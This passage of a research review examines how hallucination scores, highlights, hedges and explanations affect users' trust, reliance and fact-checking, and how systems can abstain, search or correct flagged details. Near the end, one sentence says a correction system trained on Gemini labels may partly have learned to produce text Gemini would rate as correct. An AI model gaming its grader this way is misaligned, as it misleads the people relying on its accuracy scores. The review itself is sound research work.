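Whether that loss of trust is bad depends on how accurate the answers were. The researchers knew of errors in two of the nine. The answer on fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, and the one on vaccines misstated the ages for which its source recommended a booster. Highlights significantly lowered trust in both, as a monitor should. They also lowered trust in the answers on tax, healthcare and climate change. Conflicting evidence is easy to find in policy debates and doesn't make a claim false, so the orange highlights may have caused unnecessary doubt there. Li and Aral did not compare people's trust with the accuracy of the claims, so the experiment can't show how much of the doubt was warranted.

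The result for links is more worrying, because people trusted a bad link as much as a good one. For the bad versions, the researchers replaced one link in each of seven answers with a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). The other links stayed valid, so the experiment shows that people overlook one bad link among good ones. An entirely invented list might be easier to notice.

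People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those who saw plain text, but they still did not react to the bad links. People who saw highlights spent five seconds less than the plain-text group, so their lower trust did not come from reading more carefully.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

Average trust ratings can't show whether people trust the right answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this directly by asking 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, using only the model's written explanation. Each person judged 40 answers to either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions.

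The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error and AUC for each.

| Model and measure | Model's confidence | Users, ordinary explanation | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
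| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's token probabilities distinguished them much better. People also overestimated the models' accuracy, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered all levels of model confidence, and GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger sample of the same trivia. Someone who roughly knew the model's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

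Both gaps narrowed when an explanation's wording matched the model's confidence. The models wrote explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each participant saw these at random. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. The last column therefore simulates a chatbot with consistently reliable wording, which no participant actually used.

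The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give the best results on the same ratings, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the users' AUC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 0.20, still better than with the ordinary explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a negligible difference. Both figures are low because the phrases in this comparison were unrelated to the model's confidence. If an operator attaches a low score to a long, detailed answer, the detail may raise users' confidence more than the score lowers it.

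Judging the model more accurately also didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. They could tell when to doubt its answers but rarely knew a better one.

### A useful score can leave average trust unchanged

With GPT-3.5, matched wording helped people partly by halving their overconfidence, so more appropriate trust meant trusting the model less. This seems to conflict with the idea that a good score should build trust.

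The chatbot in the earlier example gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its display flags 25 answers, 15 of them wrong. A flagged answer therefore has a 40% chance of being right, and an unflagged one has a 93% chance. A user whose trust matches these chances will have an average trust of 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 93%, or 80%. A user who had no display but knew the chatbot's overall accuracy would also have an average trust of 80%, so the display leaves average trust unchanged even though it is very useful.

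A score should change a user's average trust only if the user's initial belief about the chatbot's accuracy was wrong. If the chatbot answers correctly 80% of the time, someone who began by trusting every answer at 95% should end up 15 points lower on average, and someone who began at 60% should end up 20 points higher. A rise in average trust is therefore an improvement only if users previously underrated the chatbot. To find out whether a score works, an operator has to compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones.

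*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) proposes measuring false trust as the share of the answers users accept that are wrong. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve.

People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them. People who also saw arguments for and against each answer accepted the same share, but their false trust was 40.9% instead of 47.3%. The overall acceptance rate doesn't show this difference, though with only 25 people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

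In Palod and colleagues' study, explanations arguing only for the answer raised acceptance to 66.0%, but false trust was 43.9%, lower than with no explanation. This gives reason to be careful with their conclusion that such explanations increase false trust.

### Why the studies disagree

Do and colleagues found that nearly every way of marking an answer raised trust, while Li and Aral found that highlights lowered it. Do's participants had a reliable source text beside an answer that was about half wrong, so they had little trust in the unmarked version, and marks that agreed with the source gave them a reason to think better of the system. Li and Aral's participants read plausible answers without a source text to check them against, so for many of them an orange mark would have been the first sign of a problem.

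The studies also differed in whether they asked about one response or the chatbot's responses in general. Li and Aral asked whether "this response" was accurate and trustworthy, and an orange mark on the response is a reason to say no. Warren and colleagues asked about trust in "the responses from this AI chatbot", which includes future answers. A user could reasonably distrust a marked sentence but think more highly of the chatbot for marking it.

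*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links each claim in a scholarly answer to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model 0.44 standard deviations less with the display than without it, but relied on the model about as much. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that people became more sceptical of the model while trusting the whole system more.

The results also depend on what participants could compare. Participants in Do's study rated the plain answer first and then versions of the same text with marks, which draws attention to whatever the marks add. Each participant in Warren's study saw only one version, which makes small differences harder to detect but is closer to how people encounter a new feature.

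The topic can also change the result. Li and Aral's highlights significantly lowered trust on five of their nine topics, but not on gun control, immigration, police oversight or jobs replaced by AI. People may already have firm opinions on some of these. An operator should therefore be wary of applying any single figure, positive or negative, to its own product.

### Learning what a score is worth

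Warren's interviewees wanted to know how a chatbot had calculated its confidence, but such explanations may change trust less than they hoped. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Li and Aral's explanation of how AI search works also had no overall effect on trust.

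Experience can have a much larger effect. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 trials, participants immediately learned whether they had judged the AI correctly. Some groups got scores that were too high, too low or reversed. In the reversed scores, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

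| Type of score | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for scores that were too high or too low. But 44% of the group given a reversed score failed to learn it, compared with under 15% in the other groups. A poorly calibrated score is therefore less of a problem than one whose direction users misunderstand, at least if users find out how each answer turned out.

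To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that a person converts a stated confidence c into a believed accuracy v:

v = σ(b + w × ln(c/(1 − c)))

This has the same form as Platt scaling, except that the user does the correction. The term b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to the score. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Someone with these values would treat a score of 85% as 86% but a score of 30% as 50%. If Warren's participants interpreted the numbers in a similar way, they would have taken "30% confident" to mean an even chance, which may help explain why low-confidence indicators had so little effect.

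After each trial, b changes by a learning rate times the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. Suppose the AI reports 50% confidence and is wrong. The person gave it a 65% chance of being right, so the difference is −0.65. With a learning rate of 0.2, b falls from 0.60 to 0.47, and the person will treat the next score of 50% as 62%. Sensitivity, w, changes in a similar way, but by more when the score is far from 50%.

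Chatbot users have a much harder time learning, because most never find out whether an answer was right and the rest may find out only weeks later. The scores in the dot experiment were also unusually informative, since an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that led to both overreliance and underreliance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. This fits the large effect of the reveal in Warren's experiment.

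### Weeks of use and workplaces

Few studies appear to have examined how a hallucination score affects acceptance over weeks of use, or in a workplace. The experiments above were short. Participants averaged about six minutes in Warren's and about fourteen in Li and Aral's, and half of Li and Steyvers's participants finished within nine. Ryser and colleagues, who collected their data at a single point in time, call for studies that follow users through repeated use and software updates.

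Surveys of existing users can't fill this gap. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more often also trusted it more. Good experiences may have built their trust, or students who trusted it from the start may have used it more.

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) provides the closest evidence from a work setting, though it was a small exploratory study and did not test a score. Participants were more willing to use a chatbot than a dashboard in several situations. But when they were asked which they would use based on confidence, their preference shifted towards the dashboard. They often attributed their low confidence to the chatbot's opacity and possible inconsistency. A score might ease concerns about opacity, but it could worsen concerns about inconsistency if it changes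 between similar answers.

An operator's own records are also of limited help. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records show what users type next but reveal little about what they believe or later decide. A user who stops visiting may have lost trust in the chatbot or finished a project.

A better test would show the score to a random half of users for several months and compare how often each half returned. The operator would also need to check a sample of the answers people used, because Li and Aral's results with bad links show that a display can increase trust without justification.

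## What the score does to reliance, checking and accuracy

A hallucination score can make people follow an AI's answers less often, whether those answers are right or wrong. It leads to appropriate reliance only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and users follow 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. An alarming display makes users warier of every answer, so they follow 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. An informative display makes them warier only of wrong answers, so they still follow 40 right answers but only 20 wrong ones. Both displays prevent ten errors, so they would look equally good in a study that counted only overreliance, even though the alarming display also stops users from following ten right answers.

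The two displays differ in the gap between the share of right answers that people follow and the share of wrong answers that they follow. This gap is 20 percentage points without a display, 20 with the alarming one, and 40 with the informative one. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the AI is right half the time, a user's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. In that setting, a display that doesn't widen the gap can't improve accuracy, even if it changes how often people agree with the AI.

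### Scores on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel before deciding.

A quarter of the participants saw no scores. The others saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each argument for and against the main claim, or the answer with its less probable words shaded in red. The table uses the estimates in the paper's text, and the gap column shows the difference between the two columns before it.

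| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. But agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the gap between the two hardly changed. None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. The gap in agreement was smallest with a single score for the whole answer, though this could also be due to chance.

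The paper's results table gives different estimates from the text. It puts agreement with wrong answers at 47.2% without scores and 58.3% with shaded words, which would mean that the shading made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures in the text average 67.2% and 73.0%, which fits the overall agreement rates better, but neither set shows that people improved at telling the two apart.

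Red marks made people agree more, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest this is because word-level scores reassure users locally. Most words in a fluent answer are probable, so most of the text stays unshaded, and readers may take it as verified, as they do with untagged headlines. Some participants used the shading as an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise".

When people saw scores on reasoning steps, they checked outside sources less often, but their agreement with the model did not change. They clicked a link in 31.8% of trials, down from 55.7%, and searched the web in 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The researchers suspect that people studied the diagram instead of outside sources, which would be dangerous if the scores were wrong.

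The searches fell mostly where they were least needed, however. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of wrong answers, about the overall rate without scores, but on only 15.7% of right ones. They checked less and chose better what to check, and their accuracy barely changed. (The link figures are less dependable, because the paper's separate rates for right and wrong answers, 11.8% and 20.4%, can't average 31.8%.)

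Checking less may not have hurt their accuracy much, because checking rarely settled these questions. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

The experiment can't show which level of detail is best, since the scoring method differed at each level. GPT-4o mini rated its own whole answers and reasoning steps, while the word scores came from token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that products would score them the same way. They also left the scores uncalibrated, so the results apply to scores that are easy to obtain and may not hold for a better monitor.

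### Why good advice suffers too

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time.

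The analysis covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, since someone who already agrees has no choice to make. It measures how often people switched when the advice was right and when it was wrong. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, with its improbable words highlighted, or as an argument that never stated the answer.

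| LSAT advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlights clearly reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. The drop in following correct advice was not statistically significant on its own. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the ratio of the two rates, and the improvement in that ratio was not significant either.

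One likely reason is that the highlights had little to do with whether the advice was wrong. They marked words that GPT-4o had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger red below about 37%. A low probability often reflects a choice of wording rather than an error.

The participants also had no good way to resolve their doubts. The researchers had asked them not to use outside help, and they had answered only 36% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own. Keeping one's first answer is an easy response to a red mark, but it means rejecting good advice as well as bad.

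The jar estimates allowed a finer measure, called weight of advice. Someone who guesses 300 beans, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. With highlights, 30% of people adopted good advice almost completely, down from 47% without them. When the advice was bad, 77% avoided adopting it to that extent, up from 68%, though this result was borderline. People seem to have hedged between their own estimate and the AI's whether or not the advice was good.

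None of the changes to the advice significantly improved final accuracy on either task. On the LSAT questions, participants' final accuracy was 46.1%, but it would have been 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Across all groups, participants' confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. This difference was significant on its own only in the highlighting condition.

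The reminder did best on the LSAT questions, but it didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance in the jar task. Two logic questions are little evidence for recommending it, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed message over time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which another general warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

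### Pointing to the likely error

Highlights worked best in the car-shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, where red marks showing which numbers to doubt roughly doubled the share of correct choices on a question that the search tool tended to get wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne note in *The Decision to Verify* that without such help, people using the tool tended to accept its first answer even on difficult tasks.

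Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting the parts of an AI's code suggestions that a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting improbable words. Programmers need to know what to change, and an improbable variable name may work perfectly well, so marking it wastes their attention. Bo and colleagues mention that users may find highlights of likely edits easier to interpret than the highlights in their own study.

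A hallucination monitor should have the same advantage when its training labels mark false details, as Obeso and colleagues' labels do. The experiments with word-level scores on medical answers and LSAT advice both used token probabilities, which signal error less well. Their disappointing results are therefore poor evidence against highlights from a trained probe.

The effect of a hedge also depends on its wording. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people an AI search engine's answers to medical questions, and some of the answers were wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but", while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. Yazan and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, people who could consult the AI checked facts less often and did worse than people without it. A good hedge may therefore only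 partly reduce the harm of offering an unreliable answer.

People may also respond differently to the same hedge in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants only the opening of an AI's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants were more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese than its English translation.

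This makes sense if hedging is more common in Japanese and therefore carries less information. In tests that required some expression of certainty, GPT-4o used weak ones in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more than in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedging does not protect Japanese speakers, because they discount it. An operator that turns scores into words should test the wording in each language.

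### Explanations and false trust

An explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing, even though, unlike a bare score, it seems to give people a reason to accept or reject the answer. In Palod and colleagues' test with science and mathematics problems, the false-trust measure combined how people treated right and wrong answers. Separating the two changes which explanations appear to help.

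| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that explanations persuade people regardless of correctness unless they give both sides. Showing people the full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people told right answers from wrong ones as well as they did with arguments on both sides. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

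One advantage of arguments on both sides is that people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. This matters most where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But the groups were so small that differences of a few points are weak evidence.

A larger experiment by Kim and other colleagues (2025), which Blanchard and colleagues review, gives better evidence of false trust. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation was noticeably inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues think sources help by making an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

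### Who checks, and what they open

Sources can make checking easier only for people who check. To see who does, Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and recorded the pages they visited with a browser extension. The chatbot answered half of the questions correctly. When the question was which single man-eating animal had the most human victims, it wrongly answered a mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress.

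Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. How often people checked did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so they weren't directing their effort at the errors. A good score could help habitual checkers decide what to skip and give everyone else a reason to check.

People's own suspicions were a poor substitute for such a score. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone and used emojis.

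Higher accuracy was associated with more visits to other AI tools, but not with more visits to ordinary websites. The study's design may explain part of this. For each wrong answer, Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer in search results, so a quick search was likely to turn it up again. Checks on everyday questions should succeed more often.

Only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited came from links the chatbot provided. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) also found little use of references when 12 students tried nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The students had to judge whether the answers were accurate, but nobody told them to look at the references. They hovered over or clicked references at rates below 25% on every system. They used references most on ChatGPT, where the rates were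 about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots. But in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants clicked a link in more than half of the trials without scores, and the contrast suggests that checking depends heavily on the setting. Their interface put the links and a search panel beside a difficult medical question, and participants said they knew that AI could be wrong. An experiment that makes checking so prominent probably overestimates how often people check at home.

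It is also unclear whether lower trust would make people check more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that research on older decision aids often assumes it would, but that nobody had tested this directly in everyday chatbot use. Checking is easier with a chatbot than with many older aids, since users can search the web or ask again within seconds. Someone could therefore trust a chatbot and still check its answers out of habit.

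In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots less visited more outside websites. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so finding errors while checking may have lowered it. An operator should measure checking directly, because a fall in trust doesn't prove that people are checking more.

### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

Most people who ask an airline's chatbot about a refund want to finish a task and don't plan to check the answer. The airline's name may also make the answer seem official. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies relevant to such chatbots, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Most of the studies took place in related settings, such as quizzes or shopping searches.

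The review suggests that specific guidance works better than a general warning. For example, a bank could tell customers that its chatbot often gets fee dates wrong and highlight the fee dates in each answer. Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch errors in three tasks. By contrast, an intervention by Spearing and colleagues lowered people's trust in AI as a source but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

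None of the reviewed studies compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one under the same conditions, so it remains untested whether people scrutinise some subjects more than others. Blanchard and colleagues also caution that marketing can undo the effect of a warning, because a company that advertises its assistant as reliable encourages customers to treat its answers as already checked.

People can also fail to use a right answer. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios, some of them with a language model's help. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. A hallucination score can't close a gap of that size by itself, because most of the loss occurred in the interaction between people and models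 that could have given the right answer.

### When a score helps

What happens after a flag helps explain these results. The earlier chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and flags 25, of which 15 are wrong. We assume that checking never leads a user to drop a right answer.

| What the user does | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 80 |
| Checks the 25 flagged answers and fixes 90% of the errors | 93.5 |
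| Checks the 25 flagged answers and fixes 20% of the errors | 83 |
| Checks 25 answers at random and fixes 90% of the errors | 84.5 |
| Replaces flagged answers with guesses that are right 30% of the time | 77.5 |

The score has to be informative, because checking the flagged answers fixes three times as many errors as checking the same number at random. The user also needs an effective way to check, since even a good score adds little if checking rarely finds the right answer. This is roughly the case for people facing the hard medical questions.

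Rejecting flagged answers without checking them can lower accuracy. Ten of the 25 flagged answers are right, so replacing all 25 with guesses helps only if more than 40% of the guesses are right. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had this problem because they rarely knew a better answer than the model's.

Palod and colleagues found that people judged the AI's answers more accurately when they said they already knew the solution. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, this group judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47.4% for those who thought they might solve the problem with more time and 46.7% for those who couldn't solve it. None of the explanations raised accuracy above 59% among people who couldn't solve the problem.

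Checking also has to be easy enough that people will do it. Few people open the links under an answer, so a product could put the relevant source passage beside the flagged date or name. The user would then only have to read one sentence, though someone still has to make sure the passage is relevant and correct.

### Real detectors and working monitors

Professional translators are unusually well placed to check for errors, because they can often confirm one by rereading the source sentence. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of them corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, while others saw likely errors highlighted using a trained detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or edits that earlier translators had agreed on. Results with the highlights based on earlier edits show how much a far better detector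 might help.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual translator, and editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted. Compared with their own work without highlights, two thirds of translators were up to twice as slow with highlights on biomedical texts, but two thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Even the highlights based on human edits differed only modestly from the automatic ones.

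A translator has to read the whole text anyway, so a highlight saves less effort than it would for someone deciding whether to check at all. A lawyer who must verify every citation is in a similar position. But the experiment had only three translators for each type of highlight in each language, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

These highlights came from real detectors, but the researchers prepared them in advance. The medical and LSAT experiments also used fixed answers. This makes the groups easier to compare but leaves out follow-up questions, delays and the possibility that a live monitor will fail on an unexpected topic.

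Leiser and colleagues built a detector that worked on new answers but didn't measure how it affected people's decisions. They showed five people videos of ChatGPT and of their prototype, HILL, answering the same four questions. One person said they would look again at an answer with a low confidence score. Another thought 77% was too low to rely on. Rejecting answers on that basis would have helped little, because HILL's average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

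The car-shopping experiment comes closest to a live test that measures people's decisions. Participants sent their own queries to the search tool, which marked the figures it gave according to the model's confidence in them. But it marked only numbers about cars, and the striking result came from a single question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a general hallucination monitor would help people with their own questions. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of how people respond to hallucinations from organisations' chatbots are rare, so operators have little evidence from ordinary use.

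## Acting on the score: stopping, removing, rewriting and user settings

Many people ignore warnings or have no good way to check them, so an operator may prefer a system that acts automatically on a high score. The table lists the main actions a score can trigger.

| Action | When it suits | What the system does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Short questions with one answer | Stops and replies "I don't know" | Lost right answers |
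| Search and rewrite | The fact is on record somewhere | Fetches evidence and revises the passage | Delay, search fees, changed meaning |
| Escalate | Errors are expensive | Sends the question to a stronger model or a person | Higher fees or staff time |
| Remove | The answer works without the detail | Deletes the passage | Lost true details |
| Make vague | A rough fact is still useful | Turns "in 1950" into "in the 1950s" | Lost precision |
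| Ask the user to check | The user can check quickly | Shows a flag, ideally with a source | The user's time, and errors nobody checks |

### Stopping the answer

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Their system checked the probe's score for every token. If any score passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer and replied with something like "I don't know". The table compares each model's results without monitoring and with a threshold of 0.5. The last column is calculated from the other two.

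| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% |

For every 100 questions, the 70B model alone gave about 21 right answers and 55 wrong ones. With the monitor, it gave about 9.6 right and 9.5 wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of right answers too high for practical use.

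Whether they are right depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points. The monitor removes about 45 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so it raises the model's total when k is above roughly 0.26. But when k is above about 1.02, the remaining wrong answers outweigh the right ones, and declining every question would be better. This applies to drug doses, where an error does far more harm than a right answer does good.

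With the same error rates, the monitor would remove more right answers from a more accurate model. If the model gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the monitor would leave 36 right and three or four wrong. Accuracy would rise to about 91%, but the model would decline about 60% of the questions. An operator would probably choose a higher threshold and accept more wrong answers.

Stopping at any high score also suits short answers much better than long ones. At a 10% false positive rate per detail, it would stop most fully correct answers with 20 details. Often the system can decline just one part instead. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, gives the example of a document that states where an event took place but not when. Giving the place and withholding the date is more useful than refusing the whole question.

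Stopping halfway also means the user may already have read the doubtful words. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues for a gate that withholds an answer before any of it appears. Mrykhin and Malykh's early score could serve as this gate, and would also save the computation needed to generate an answer that nobody sees.

### Searching for evidence and trying again

The simplest alternative to abstention is to make the model try again until an answer scores below the threshold. This helps less than one might expect because it selects for errors that the monitor misses. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 80% of the time, and the monitor flags 72% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The model will need about two and a half attempts on average, and the answer that finally passes will still be wrong 55% of the time.

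The calculation also assumes that the attempts differ. A model that repeats the same mistake will get about the same score each time, so the mistake will either pass on the first attempt or never pass.

A second attempt is more likely to be correct when the model has new evidence. Huang reports that adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its share of fully correct answers by 47 percentage points on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes recently changed facts. Going from one search result to five added 9.2 points, while going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0. GPT-4 is old and the questions favoured search, so the gain would be smaller for most questions today. The experiment searched for every question. A system could instead use a hallucination score to search only when an answer is doubtful, but it would then miss confident errors.

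Using search to correct an answer can replace one error with another. If the first result names a former office-holder, the new answer will match its source but be out of date.

Revising an answer may also change its intended meaning. Huang compares two editing systems, EFEC and RARR, that received the same drafts and evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the score for support from sources by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90% of cases. An operator that measured only support would choose EFEC.

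*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring a repaired answer again with the same measures and escalating it if the problem remains. A different detector would be a better second check, because the first is likely to miss the same errors again. If the repair used a document, the obvious check is to compare the new sentence with that document.

### Correcting details as the model writes

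*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects an answer while the model is still writing it. One probe finds each checkable detail and another scores it. If the score passes 0.7, the system asks the model in a separate conversation to keep the detail, retract it or correct it. The model writes 32 responses. The system picks the most common of the three actions, uses further probes to choose the best response of that type, and inserts it into the answer. The model then continues writing with the correction in its context.

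The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B to make better corrections and report that it produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. The model seems to have written more cautiously after a correction.

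Out of every 100 hallucinations, the model fixed only about 12 and properly retracted 20. It mishandled another 24, and the monitor missed the remaining 44. The answers still contained 59.1 checkable details on average, slightly fewer than the original model's 63.6. Adding the monitor and inserted corrections to the original model, without any training, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled both the training data and the test results, so the system may partly have learned to produce text that Gemini would label as correct. Repeated or severe corrections also occasionally made the text incoherent. But for long answers, correction looks more promising than the abstention that Obeso and colleagues tested, because the user keeps the rest of the answer when one date is doubtful.

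To erase doubtful words instead of adding a correction, a system has to return the model to its earlier state. For some models, the system must save that state in advance, because certain layers keep a running summary that can't simply be shortened. *CLOSE* (2026), which works with models that describe images, saves the state of the last 16 steps. After restoring a saved state, Qwen3.5-9B continued exactly as in normal generation in all 16 tests. When it reprocessed the earlier text instead, the continuation differed in three tests. Sixteen steps is enough to erase a name or date but may not reach the start of a sentence.

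The system also has to decide when an intervention ends. With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it could switch the intervention on and off at every word. *HALMES* (2026), also designed for models that process images, starts intervening only after several scores above a high threshold and stops at a lower one. The delay prevents reactions to a single odd token, but a monitor for names and dates can't wait long, since an invented year may be only one or two tokens.

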